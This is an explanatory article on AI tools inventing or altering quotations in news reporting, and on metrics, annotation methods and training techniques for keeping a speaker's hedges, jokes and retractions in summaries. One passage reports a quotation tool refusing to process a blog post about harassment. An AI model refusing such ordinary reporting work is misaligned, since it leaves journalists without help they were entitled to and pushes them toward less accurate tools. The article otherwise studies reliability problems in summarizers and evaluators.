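| Person quoted | What the writer started with | How it became a quotation | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh | His blog post | ChatGPT reworded it, and the reporter took the result for his exact words | Summary rendered as a quotation |
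| Bell and others | Reports, in some cases | The writer relied on AI summaries, and it is unclear who added the quotation marks | Some summaries, some inventions |
| Poilievre | His views on Canadian politics | An AI tool summarized them and added quotation marks | Summary rendered as a quotation |
| Swisher and others | Genuine quotations, in some cases | AI changed them while editing the book | Altered quotations, possibly some inventions |

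Edwards wanted exact words but lost them while gathering material, whereas Rosenbaum, by his own account, had some exact words and lost them later. A single check at the research stage might have prevented the errors in Edwards's article, but not those in Rosenbaum's book.

None of the four cases clearly involves real words credited to the wrong person. That error may be harder to notice, because anyone who searches for the words will find them. When Bell searched for the line about immersive understanding, Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, directed her to a speech by someone else that quoted her on a different subject. A hurried writer could easily have credited her with the other speaker's words.

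People outside the newsroom or publisher helped to expose all four cases. Shambaugh and Ars Technica's readers spotted the quotes falsely attributed to his blog. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, noticed the false quotes in the newsletter and investigated them for NRC. Iris questioned the Poilievre quote, and Mullin questioned Rosenbaum's. They could do this because the supposed sources were public. Readers of an interview usually can't hear the recording, so only the reporter and the speaker could detect a false quotation. After an hour's conversation, the speaker may not remember her exact words.

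### How often AI assistants misquote the news

We can't tell from public scandals how common the problem is. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of AI mistakes in the press, but it includes only errors that someone caught, and many involve fake authors rather than fake quotes.

For a BBC study published in February 2025, BBC journalists reviewed answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or absent from the article. If these errors were independent, an answer with five quotations would have about an even chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster, so more answers would have no errors and the rest would have several.

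The figure combines changed wording with words that weren't in the article, so it doesn't show how many of the quotations were really summaries or whether the changes altered the meaning. The assistants also had to find the articles and answer a question, whereas a summarizer already has the transcript. That should make quoting easier, although Edwards's experience suggests that having the text doesn't guarantee accurate quotations.

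The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with journalists in 18 countries. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, including serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. These are shares of answers, and they cover outdated facts and missing sources as well as misquotation, so they are not comparable with the BBC's 13%. The two organizations also published a toolkit that describes what makes a good answer to a news question and which problems AI companies need to fix.

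Both studies tested assistants from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may quote more accurately, but the 2026 cases show that false quotations were still reaching print.

### Who is to blame

Most of the people involved have blamed the failure to check. The New York Times editors wrote that their reporter should have verified the tool's output, and Edwards took full responsibility. Vandermeersch wrote that he should "of course" have verified the quotes, and Rosenbaum wrote that catching the errors was his job. The argument for this view is that a writer with a byline promises to stand behind the words, and readers can hold no one else to that promise. Bell fears that blaming a chatbot leaves nobody accountable.

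In at least one case, the quotations would also have been easy to check. Aftermath points out that Shambaugh's post was only a couple of pages long and in plain English. Edwards had the full text when he pasted it into ChatGPT, so he could have searched it for each quotation in seconds.

Others put more of the blame on the tools. Aftermath argues that AI can't do the basic tasks its sellers advertise, and copying a sentence exactly is about as basic as any. Rosenbaum asks whether false but charming answers are part of the AI companies' business model. His evidence is thin. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply, crediting it to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". A chatbot's answer is not a statement by the company, so the essay comes close to making the kind of mistake it describes.

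A better argument against the tools is that their summaries and exact quotations can look identical on the screen. In the Poilievre case, the software added the misleading punctuation. In Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026*, Dylan Freedman and James O'Toole, who work on AI tools at the New York Times, propose restricting what a tool can display so that an unsupported claim can't look like a verified one, and always including source links in the output. Freedman considers tools for reporters less risky than tools for readers because a reporter can filter out the mistakes, but in all four of these cases a writer was supposed to do that.

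Better design also has limits. Edwards started with a tool meant to extract exact words and turned to a general chatbot only when that tool refused to process the post. Much of the news involves harassment, violence and crime, so if a quotation tool rejects such material, reporters will often use something else just when accuracy matters most. The tool's refusal and Edwards's failure to check both contributed to the error.

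Some critics also point to the companies that employ journalists. Harrison Dupré notes that many media executives are urging their staff to find uses for AI while clear ethical guidelines remain scarce. Bell faults publishers for believing technology companies that offer to help journalism. She also cites the columnist Fintan O'Toole, who suspects that publishers looking for "responsible use" are really looking for ways to cut jobs. These criticisms may explain the pressure on newsrooms in general, but they fit these cases poorly. Ars Technica and Mediahuis both had clear rules, Edwards was working while ill, and Vandermeersch attributed his own use of AI to enthusiasm.

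The writer should be responsible for a false quotation, because only the writer can decide not to publish it. That doesn't necessarily make the writer liable for libel, since in the United States a misquoted public figure must prove more than carelessness. But blaming the writer does little to prevent the next error. Edwards covered AI for a living and Vandermeersch had warned colleagues about this mistake, so another reminder to be careful would probably not have helped either of them. A tool that showed each quotation beside the original passage might have helped, provided it opened the source.

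## Faithfulness metrics and what they miss

A tool that shows each quotation beside the original passage could prevent many false quotations, but most of a summary is paraphrase, which nobody can verify by searching a transcript. Researchers have therefore developed automatic faithfulness scores. Some count shared words, some test whether the transcript entails the summary, some check whether the two yield the same answers to questions, and some use an LLM judge. Researchers designed these scores mostly to catch wrong facts, and each kind can miss some of the errors in the bad summary of Reyes.

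### Word overlap

The standard score for summaries is *ROUGE*, which dates from 2004. It compares a summary with a *reference*, usually a summary written by a person. Feng, Feng and Qin (2021), in *A Survey on Dialogue Summarization*, describe its three common versions. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The usual result is an F1 score, which for ROUGE-1 is:

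F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference)

Take Reyes's own sentence, "The line will probably open by June," as a seven-word reference.

| Summary | Words | Shared words | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line will open by June. | 6 | 6 | 12/13 = 0.92 |
| The line will not open by June. | 7 | 6 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| She expects a June opening but is not certain. | 9 | 1 | 2/16 = 0.125 |

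The only fair summary scores by far the lowest, below even a summary that says the opposite of what Reyes said. Some versions of ROUGE treat "opening" and "open" as the same word, but that raises the fair summary's score only to 0.25. ROUGE-2 gives the flat summary 0.73 and the fair one zero.

The ranking would change if the person writing the reference had chosen other words. Against the reference "She expects a June opening but is not certain", the flat summary scores only 0.13. A ROUGE score therefore depends on how closely a summary matches one person's phrasing, and that person can be wrong too. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports factual errors in about 17% of the human-written references it checked. In the same study, three summarizers designed to improve on a standard model made more factual errors than it did,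 although their designers had reported better ROUGE scores.

### Entailment

To score entailment, a model reads a passage and a claim and estimates how likely it is that the first guarantees the truth of the second. SummaC, a popular method from 2022, does this for every pairing of a source sentence with a summary sentence. In its simplest version, each summary sentence keeps only its best match, and the score is the average of those:

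Score = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(source sentence i, summary sentence j)

Here E is the estimated probability of entailment and n is the number of sentences in the summary. Suppose the entailment model makes no mistakes and each clause of the bad Reyes summary is a separate sentence. The method then rejects the June claim, because "will probably open" does not entail "will open". It also rejects the claim that the line is a vanity project, because Reyes's sentence entails only that her predecessor called it one.

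Even a flawless entailment model, if it compares each claim with one transcript sentence at a time, would accept the claim based on Reyes's joke about the mayor, because her words, taken literally, entail it. It would also accept the 40 million figure, because she says "We are 40 million over budget" and withdraws the number only in the next sentence. It would reject the correct claim, "The line is 14 million over budget", because her correction, "Sorry, scratch that, 14 million", doesn't mention a budget, and no other single sentence entails the claim.

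Longer passages help with a correction like this one. Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026), in *SAUCE*, compare claims with chunks of five lines. They designed their method for phone calls and produce two scores:

1. **Faithfulness.** GPT-4o breaks the summary into single facts. A smaller entailment model compares each fact with every chunk of the conversation. A fact counts as supported if any chunk scores above a threshold, and the result is the share of supported facts.
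2. **Coverage.** GPT-4o lists the 20 most important facts in the conversation, five separate times. The entailment model checks how many of them the summary includes.

The output also lists which facts passed and which failed, so an editor can go straight to the doubtful ones. But because a claim needs only one matching chunk to pass, the method can accept a claim that the speaker later took back. If Reyes forecasts June early in the interview and withdraws the forecast half an hour later, the chunk with the forecast still supports the claim.

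Sung and colleagues first tested the entailment step on an existing collection of statements about recorded calls, some supported by the call and some not.

| Text searched | Threshold | Supported statements accepted | Unsupported statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant passage | 0.90 | 88.4% | 63.6% |
| The whole call | 0.90 | 92.2% | 39.7% |
| The whole call | 0.98 | 85.0% | 61.4% |

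Searching the whole call makes it more likely that some chunk will resemble an unsupported statement, and at the lower threshold the method accepted about 60% of unsupported statements. Some of the labels are doubtful, so the true rate may be lower. Sung and colleagues still chose 0.90 because they cared more about recognizing supported facts. A newsroom worried about misattribution should choose a stricter threshold and accept more false alarms.

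Two of the wrongly accepted statements would be serious errors in an interview summary. One caller remembered her mother "getting in trouble if" someone was sick, and the method accepted the statement that the mother had got in trouble for getting sick. Another caller said that "he plays" on the sitcom *Murphy Brown*, and the method accepted the statement that the caller plays on it.

The main experiment used calls in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian. GPT-4o summarized each call in 200 words, working either from a human translation or from automatic transcription and translation. The automatic steps lowered average faithfulness only slightly, from 0.94–0.98 to 0.91–0.95, but coverage fell by 13% to 40%, depending on the language. With garbled input, GPT-4o wrote vaguer summaries, which are easier for the source to support. A summary that said only "Reyes discussed the budget" would be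 perfectly faithful in this sense but would leave out what Reyes said about it.

An average can also hide a serious error. In one Spanish call, a man named Carlos drove the speaker to a visit and received no help there. The summary of the automatic version mentions "the lack of interest shown by Carlos", when in fact someone else neglected him. That summary still scored 0.84 for faithfulness.

Twelve people also ranked summaries from four models. Their judgments of informativeness correlated moderately with the coverage score (a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Their judgments of accuracy had a correlation of only 0.26 with the faithfulness score, barely above the 0.23 for one version of SummaC. The participants agreed with each other on only 60% of the pairs, so the small difference between the two metrics means little.

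### Question answering

Other methods turn the summary into a quiz. One model writes questions that the summary answers, another answers them from the summary and again from the transcript, and the score is the average overlap between the two sets of answers. For the bad summary, the quiz might go like this:

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
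| When will the line open? | By June | By June | Accepts the lost hedge |
| Who will drive the first tram? | The mayor | The mayor | Accepts the joke |
| How far over budget is the line? | 40 million | 14 million | Catches the withdrawn figure |
| Who thinks it is a vanity project? | Reyes | Her predecessor | Catches the misattribution |

This method can catch the withdrawn figure because the model answers from the whole transcript, which includes the correction. But short answers leave out how sure the speaker was, so the method misses the hedge, which an entailment test can catch. The results also depend on the questions, since "What is the line?" would get the answer "a vanity project" from both texts. Someone checking interviews could add fixed questions such as "How sure is Reyes about this?" and "Did she mean it seriously?", though the model could still misread the joke.

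### LLM judges

An LLM judge can read the whole transcript and apply any criteria its user writes down, so it could in principle detect all four errors. G-Eval, an influential early method, prompts a model to reason step by step before giving a score. But LLM judges are often overconfident that a text is faithful, according to several studies cited in *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025). That paper trains a model to combine several metrics, and the combined score matched human ratings more closely in every area tested. Combining metrics helps little with jokes, however, if all of the metrics measure only literal meaning.

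*Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024) split the judge's evaluation of meeting summaries into smaller steps. For each of eight error types, GPT-4o listed possible errors, rated their severity, and gave the summary a score from 0 (no problem) to 5. In the full version, several copies of the model challenged and refined the result at each step. The system also compared its ratings with human ones and used the differences as feedback.

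The new system worked better than the older scores on 170 summaries with human labels. A good metric should give lower scores to summaries that contain errors, so its correlation with the presence of an error should be negative. For invented content, the correlation was −0.33 for the new system and −0.26 for a version of G-Eval. It was +0.19 for ROUGE-L, which means summaries with invented content tended to get slightly higher scores.

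The eight error types are omission, repetition, incoherence, unclear references, invented content, language, structure and irrelevance. None covers a lost hedge or a misread joke. If a summary turned a speaker's hedged forecast into "The line will open by June", the judge would have to treat it as invented content or ignore it.

The way the system combines the scores would also hide a single serious error. It takes a weighted average of the eight scores, with slightly more weight on invented content, omission and irrelevance, and converts it to a mark out of 10. Suppose a summary credits Reyes with her predecessor's opinion, and the judge gives it the worst possible score for invented content and perfect scores for everything else. If the judge is equally confident about all eight types, the average is 5 × 1.1 / 8 = 0.69, and the summary gets 8.8 out of 10. Interview summaries need a rule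 that fails any summary with a serious misattribution.

### A checklist that asks about jokes

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested lists of yes-or-no questions in which a text passes only if the judge answers yes to every one. One list includes the question that interview summaries need, which is whether the summary presents jokes, sarcasm, hypotheticals and reported speech as such, and not as real events or the speaker's own position.

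The researchers arrived at the list in three stages, using Claude Opus 5.5 to write it and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge:

1. Opus wrote ten general checks for summaries of chats and meetings. One covers lost certainty, and others cover attribution, conditions and tone.
2. Opus saw 46 summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the conversation, along with the judge's verdicts. It relaxed some checks that were stricter than the annotators and added one about paraphrased terms, which made 11.
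3. Opus reviewed the list for gaps without any new labels. It tightened several checks and added three, including the one about jokes. Another of the new checks asks whether the summary reports the final version of a figure or plan that changed during the conversation, which would cover Reyes's 40 million.

The check about jokes therefore came from a model's description of what a good summary needs, not from errors that people had marked. It has no special weight in the list, since a summary fails if it gets a "no" on any check.

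The third stage made the list worse overall. On 100 other summaries, the judge had passed 40 of the 51 that people considered consistent. After the review it passed 28 of them, and after a second review it passed 30. The two reviews together raised the number of inconsistent summaries it caught from 40 to only 42 out of 49.

This doesn't show that asking about jokes was a mistake, because the same review also removed allowances for loose phrasing and reasonable interpretation, and Asgari and colleagues don't report a separate result for the new check. Adding checks is itself risky when a summary has to pass all of them. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good summaries, and their mistakes are independent, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) will pass all ten.

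The researchers do offer a way to judge a single check. When a summary fails, they divide responsibility equally among the checks that failed it, so each of k checks gets 1/k. (This is the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who produced it.) That share counts as credit if the summary was bad and as blame if it was good. If a summary's only fault is the joke about the mayor, and only the check about jokes fails it, that check gets full credit, since the summary would pass without it.

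This calculation works only if the labelled examples include the error the check is meant to catch. The inconsistent summaries shown in the paper get details wrong, such as changing butter to ghee. A check about jokes scores zero on examples like these, even though it might be useful on interviews. Asgari and colleagues warn that a score of zero may mean only that no example tested the check.

Their work also shows that a judge can learn from human labels to overlook hedges. They ran the same process on answers and news summaries in which other annotators had marked invented content. Those annotators had accepted slightly firmer wording, so the revised list allowed moderate strengthening of a hedge if the direction stayed the same. "The line will open by June" could pass under that instruction. The scale in *Verified Misguidance* at least has a separate level for such a sentence.

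Replacing the judge would not fix this. In a separate test on computer security reports, changing the checks raised the share of correct reports that passed from 2% to 100%, while changing the judge usually shifted it by only a few percentage points. All the judges were Claude models, so judges from different companies might disagree more.

### What annotators have counted as errors

If labels determine what a judge learns to catch, the choice of which errors to label matters. *CONFIT* (Tang, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gave an early list of eight error types for conversation summaries, including wrong tense, wrong negation and wrong *modality*, which covers words such as "may" and "should". In its example of a modality error, a summary loses a hedge by turning "School may be cancelled today" into "School is cancelled today". The researchers first labelled summaries of 19 online chats, and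 annotators later marked the same types of error in summaries of 100 chats and 20 meetings. But the errors are defined by comparing a summary with a human-written reference instead of the conversation itself, so an annotator who followed the definitions would miss a lost "may" if the reference had lost it too.

A year later, Wang and colleagues compared summaries directly with the chats, using 150 chats from the same dataset and four models' summaries of each. More than 35% of the summaries contained at least one factual error, and the worst model had errors in about half. The most common mistake was confusing who did what to whom. These models are several generations old, so the rate is only of historical interest. But the list of error types no longer included modality. It covered wrong people, pronouns, negations and details, invented events and "other", so an annotator who noticed a missing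 "probably" could only have put it under "other". More recently, *DIAL-SUMMER* included a category for claims presented as fact, but none specifically for reported speech.

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a general benchmark of 150 documents of six kinds, including 25 broadcast interviews. It defines what a good summary of each kind should cover, which for an interview includes the background, main arguments, supporting examples, counterarguments and conclusions.

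Annotators checked each summary sentence for factual errors, then which key facts the summary included. That would show whether a summary left out Reyes's main argument, but not whether it made her sound too sure of it. Four LLM judges' faithfulness scores for English summaries correlated with the human scores at 0.55 to 0.67 across all six kinds of document. The open-weight Qwen 2.5 was the best of the four at judging faithfulness but the worst at judging completeness.

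### A test built from paired transcripts

None of these datasets isolates speaker intent. One way to isolate it is to write two versions of a transcript that differ in only one respect, then check whether the summary changes as it should.

| What differs | Version A | Version B | What should change in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "The line will open by June." | "The line will probably open by June." | B's summary expresses some doubt. |
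| Tone marker | "The mayor will drive the first tram himself." | The same words, then "[laughs] Can you imagine?" | B's summary omits the remark or marks it as a joke. |
| Retraction | "We are 40 million over budget." | The same words, then "Sorry, scratch that, 14 million." | B's summary gives 14 million. |
| Filler (a control) | "The line will open by June." | "The line will open by, um, June." | Nothing |

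The test would then run as follows:

1. Annotators read one version of each transcript, never both, and label every claim. The labels could be "stands behind it", "stands behind it with doubt", "doesn't mean it literally", "withdrew it", "is reporting someone else" and "can't tell".
2. The summarizer condenses each version several times, in separate sessions, because its output can vary.
3. Other people read only the summaries and use the same labels to record what they think Reyes stands behind.
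4. The researchers compare the two sets of labels. A pair counts as correct only if the summaries of both versions are right.

The last rule prevents a summarizer from scoring well by treating every transcript the same way. A summarizer that adds "probably" to every forecast would get half of the individual hedge transcripts right but none of the pairs. The filler pair detects summarizers that treat every hesitation as doubt.

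A summarizer could also avoid errors by leaving the claim out. The prompt should therefore name the topic, for example by asking for Reyes's views on the opening date, and the researchers should report omissions separately. Leaving out the mayor is fine if Reyes is joking but omits news if she is serious.

The same pairs can test a metric. For the hedge pair, the researchers would score the same summary, "The line will open by June", against both versions of the transcript. ROUGE-1 falls from 1 to 0.92, a drop that ordinary differences in wording would hide. For the claim about 40 million, SummaC's best-match score doesn't fall at all, because the sentence that supports the claim is still in the transcript. That score wouldn't help a developer reduce errors about retractions.

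Wang and colleagues also used pairs, but they changed the summary instead of the conversation. Their software took a correct summary and swapped names, dates or numbers, or added or removed a "not". It would be easy to add a rule that deletes "probably". The researchers then counted how often a summarizer gave the correct version a higher probability than the altered one, after adjusting for length. This method takes less work because nobody has to read new summaries, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. A model may also give the better of two finished sentences a higher probability and still write the worse one when it generates a summary.

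Each passage in the paired transcripts should appear inside a full interview, because a model may keep a "probably" when summarizing a single sentence but drop it when summarizing an hour of talk. Some retractions should come long after the claim. For the tone pairs, an actor could record the same line both seriously and as a joke. Giving some summarizers the recording and others only a plain transcript would show how much of the error comes from losing the audio. Each kind of pair also needs its own score and enough examples, since a result of 80% on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

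### When annotators disagree

People will disagree about some of these labels, especially for jokes. The usual remedy is to force a decision, as Wang and colleagues did by having two people check each summary and calling in a third if the two disagreed. That works for a wrong name, because someone has usually overlooked something, but it works less well for Reyes's laugh. If three of five listeners think she was joking about the mayor and two think she was serious, the two may have noticed something real, and recording only "joke" would hide that.

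The researchers should first look for simple mistakes. An annotator who labels the 40 million as Reyes's view has probably missed "scratch that" and can correct the label after rereading the passage. If the annotators still disagree, the dataset should keep every label. Claims on which at least four of five annotators agree can count towards the main score. The rest belong in a separate set, where a summary should preserve the ambiguity, for example by quoting Reyes and mentioning that she laughed. A summary would fail if it flatly reported the mayor's plan or flatly called it a joke.

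Annotators should also decide before they see any model's opinion. Min and colleagues had experts recheck part of an earlier benchmark whose annotators had seen a label suggested by a language model. About 95% of the wrong labels matched the suggestion. When annotators instead saw arguments for and against each sentence, followed by a tentative verdict, their balanced accuracy was 93%, compared with 80% for the earlier benchmark. The comparison is not exact because the two benchmarks contain different summaries, but it shows that annotators can agree because they copied the same model.

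The published results should include annotator agreement for each kind of pair. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Min and colleagues report 0.64 for factual errors in interview summaries. If agreement on jokes were much lower, a summarizer's poor score on jokes might be due as much to inconsistent labels as to the model.

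When researchers can ask the speaker what she meant, her answer should settle the question. But it should not replace the annotators' labels, because a summarizer can use only what was in the interview, and a remark that all five listeners took seriously was probably not recognizable as a joke. Researchers should ask soon after the interview, before anything appears in print, because speakers have reasons to revise their answers. An official whose remark caused trouble, for example, may say afterwards that she was joking.

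## Training models to keep the speaker's meaning

A test of whether summaries keep a speaker's meaning can also guide training. Developers usually teach a model to summarize in two stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, training on documents paired with reference summaries adjusts the model to make each reference more probable. In *preference training*, the model learns from judgments about which of two outputs is better. Those judgments can come from people, an LLM judge, or a *reward model*, a network that developers train on people's choices to score outputs. Any of these sources could favour "Reyes said the line will open by June" over the version with "probably".

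### How training can reward the wrong summary

Fine-tuning treats the reference summary as correct. If a speaker said "will probably open" and the reference says "will open", training makes the model more likely to write "open" after "will" and less likely to write "probably". Nobody appears to have counted lost hedges in reference summaries of interviews. In a sample of science news written by people, *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that 23.9% of sentences expressed a different level of certainty from the original finding. When models rewrote the findings as news, the figure was 44% to 75%. The comparison is loose because the journalists had other sources and aims, but it suggests that copying human habits doesn't fully explain the models' changes in certainty.

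Training a summarizer on summaries written by another model could make it worse at keeping the speaker's meaning, because those summaries may already lack conversational hedges. Wake and colleagues found such hedges missing from summaries of Japanese videos, but they did not train a summarizer, so the effect on training is conjecture.

There is better evidence about human raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some with hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious. Separate groups of people rated the texts for quality and for assertiveness, and the two ratings correlated at 0.68. This may be because good texts sound more assertive, but when the researchers checked a subset themselves, they found that raters had missed more factual errors and more departures from the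 source in assertive texts. Removing hedges from a summary could therefore make its other errors harder to notice.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined preference datasets that included OpenAI's human feedback on summaries. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters preferred plain statements, which is what a hedged remark becomes when a summary drops the hedge.

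That difference is small, but reward models can react strongly to hedges. When Zhou and colleagues used one to score short replies to questions about capital cities, plain replies averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward model and four newer ones. All five scored wrong answers without a hedge higher than wrong answers with one. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer by an average of 22.6%.

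LLM judges show a similar bias. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), hedging the worse of two answers raised the accuracy of a small Llama 3 judge by 17.1%, because the judge avoided the hedged answer. Stronger judges were less affected. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gives examples of Llama models marking down job-interview answers that began with "I try to". However, the models criticized the answers as vague, and some of them were.

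The bias is partly correctable. Fein and colleagues found a pattern in the reward models' internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it before the models computed their scores. This reduced the bias in all five models without lowering their average accuracy on a general test. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead retrained reward models on contrasting examples that penalize biased preferences, and reduced their average miscalibration by 6.9%.

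Most of this evidence concerns a model's doubts about its own answer. A preference for directness makes some sense there, because a correct answer is more useful without "I'm not sure". In a summary, however, "probably" is part of what Reyes said. No published test appears to show whether reward models give a lower score to "Reyes said the line will probably open by June" when they are also given the transcript. *From 'May' to 'Is'* accordingly treats preference training as only one possible cause of lost hedges. Another possible cause is that models learned the confident style of science journalism from news articles.

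Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, tested three models that had learned from people's overall preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. On AlignScore, an entailment-based measure of faithfulness with a maximum of 100, the oldest model fell from 84.9 to 73.1, but the newest fell only from 91.4 to 90.2. These scores do not show how much of the loss involved hedges.

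### Contrastive training

*Contrastive training* shows a model correct summaries alongside corrupted ones and teaches it to tell them apart. CONFIT, by Tang and colleagues, is an early example for conversations. Their software corrupts a reference summary by swapping its nouns or its verbs. It also hides numbers, replaces names or deletes 30% of the sentences in the conversation, then has a model summarize what is left. The training minimizes a sum of three penalties:

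Total loss = L + αL_con + βL_self

L is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. L_con falls as the model's internal representations of correct summaries move closer together and farther from those of corrupted ones. L_self comes from a side task in which the model predicts whether two words came from the same speaker, which should help it identify who "I" refers to. The weights α and β set how much L_con and L_self add to the total loss.

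Tang and colleagues trained three models on 16,369 chats written by linguists. The table gives the percentage of 100 chat summaries in which annotators found two of the error types, before and after the researchers added the two penalties.

| Model | Wrong person | Wrong "may", "should" or "could" |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 37 → 17 | 6 → 1 |
| Pegasus | 25 → 18 | 3 → 5 |
| T5 | 46 → 13 | 5 → 8 |

All three models became better at tracking people, but only BART improved on words such as "may". The changes in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. None of the planted errors removed a "may", and Tang and colleagues expected the verb swaps to help only slightly with such words. Six of the seven annotators co-wrote the paper, although they did not know which model had written each summary.

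### SCOPE and preference training

Swapping nouns at random can produce sentences that no current model would write. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, get more realistic errors from the model itself:

1. They fine-tune a model on half of the training data.
2. For each document in the other half, they generate a bad summary one token at a time. Each token comes at random from either the fine-tuned model, which sees the document, or the original model, which sees only the summary so far. The original model writes fluently but has to guess the facts.
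3. They train the fine-tuned model to prefer the reference summary to the bad one.

The third step uses *direct preference optimization*, a method from 2023 that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. The loss for each pair is:

Loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a summary of the document, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before this step. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference. Suppose β is 1, the good summary reads "the line will probably open", and the bad one reads "the line will open". The loss starts at −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good summary and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or 0.22.

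SCOPE worked best when the original model supplied about 40% to 60% of the tokens in the bad summaries. With a smaller share, the bad summaries were so close to what the model being trained would normally write that training lowered the probability of good and bad summaries alike, and the output became repetitive. With a larger share, the bad summaries were too easy to recognize, and the model being trained learned little.

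SCOPE raised Llama 2 7B's AlignScore from 80.7 to 83.7 on the chats that CONFIT used, from 56.3 to 65.1 on BBC news and from 46.9 to 58.2 on medical papers. GPT-4 rated SCOPE's chat summaries more faithful than those from ordinary fine-tuning in 58% of comparisons and less faithful in 33%. Human raters compared the two methods only on descriptions of tables, preferring SCOPE in 40% of 125 cases and ordinary fine-tuning in 15%. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to current leading models.

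SCOPE also always treats the reference as the good summary. If the reference dropped Reyes's "probably", the method would push the model towards the unhedged claim.

Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by not using references. Their method generates two similar summaries of a document and scores both with two automatic metrics, one measuring entailment and the other similarity to the source. It keeps the pair only if both metrics rank the same summary higher, then trains with the same loss. This raised AlignScore for every model tested. Llama 3.2's score rose from 91.4 to 93.5 on Reddit posts and from 86.1 to 88.7 on news. Very similar pairs worked well, perhaps because their labels were more reliable. This is encouraging for preserving hedges, since two summaries may differ only by a "probably".

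Training on the metrics could still lead the model to mishandle retractions. An entailment score that checks one sentence at a time can be higher for Reyes's withdrawn 40 million than for the correct figure. The similarity score would probably be higher too, since the withdrawn claim nearly repeats her words. The pair would then pass the filter with the wrong summary marked as better.

Ye and colleagues' method produced summaries with higher faithfulness scores than general preference training did. But when they asked ChatGPT-4o mini to compare the two sets of summaries for overall quality, it chose those from their method only 39% to 43% of the time. A developer who used that judge as the reward could undo the improvement in faithfulness.

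### Planting errors about intent

The same methods could target speaker intent if the bad summaries contained errors about intent. The table shows four for the Reyes interview.

| Planted error | Good summary | Bad summary | What would make the "bad" summary right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the hedge | Reyes said the line will probably open by June. | Reyes said the line will open by June. | She said "will open". |
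| Make the joke literal | Reyes joked that the mayor would drive the first tram. | Reyes said the mayor will drive the first tram. | She was announcing a real plan. |
| Restore the withdrawn figure | Reyes said the line is 14 million over budget. | Reyes said the line is 40 million over budget. | She first said 14 million and corrected it to 40. |
| Drop "my predecessor said" | Reyes said her predecessor called the line a vanity project. | Reyes called the line a vanity project. | She gave it as her own opinion. |

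The last column is essential because, as in the test with paired transcripts, a model could otherwise do well by adding "probably" to every forecast. It could also learn to prefer longer summaries, because the good summary is longer in three of the four rows. Half of the training pairs should therefore come from transcripts that make the other summary correct, so the model has to consult the interview.

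Once people had checked that the original summaries were right, software could delete hedges and attributions from them. Jokes would take more work because someone has to decide whether the speaker was serious.

No published study appears to have trained an interview summarizer on pairs like these. CONFIT counted errors such as a dropped "may" but did not plant them. *From 'May' to 'Is'* suggests training on rewrites that preserve certainty, or penalizing rewrites that change it, but tests neither. The case for planting intent errors therefore rests on gains from planting other kinds of error.

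### The speaker's uncertainty and the model's own

A summarizer has to handle two kinds of uncertainty, which can occur separately or together. Reyes may be unsure whether the line will open by June, and the model's reading of what Reyes said may be uncertain.

| | Reyes is sure | Reyes is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is sure what she said** | Reyes said the line is 14 million over budget. | Reyes said the line will probably open by June. |
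| **The model is unsure what she said** | Reyes said the line is 14 million over budget. [Check the recording: possibly 40.] | Reyes said the line will probably open by June. [Check the recording: possibly July.] |

Most research on teaching models to express uncertainty concerns the model's own. A recent example is Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces several answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like the ones that scored well. *Metacognitive* feedback concerns how well the model judges its own performance. The method works as follows:

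1. The model answers a question several times and attaches a confidence score to each sentence.
2. Software estimates the model's actual confidence by checking how consistent its sampled answers are.
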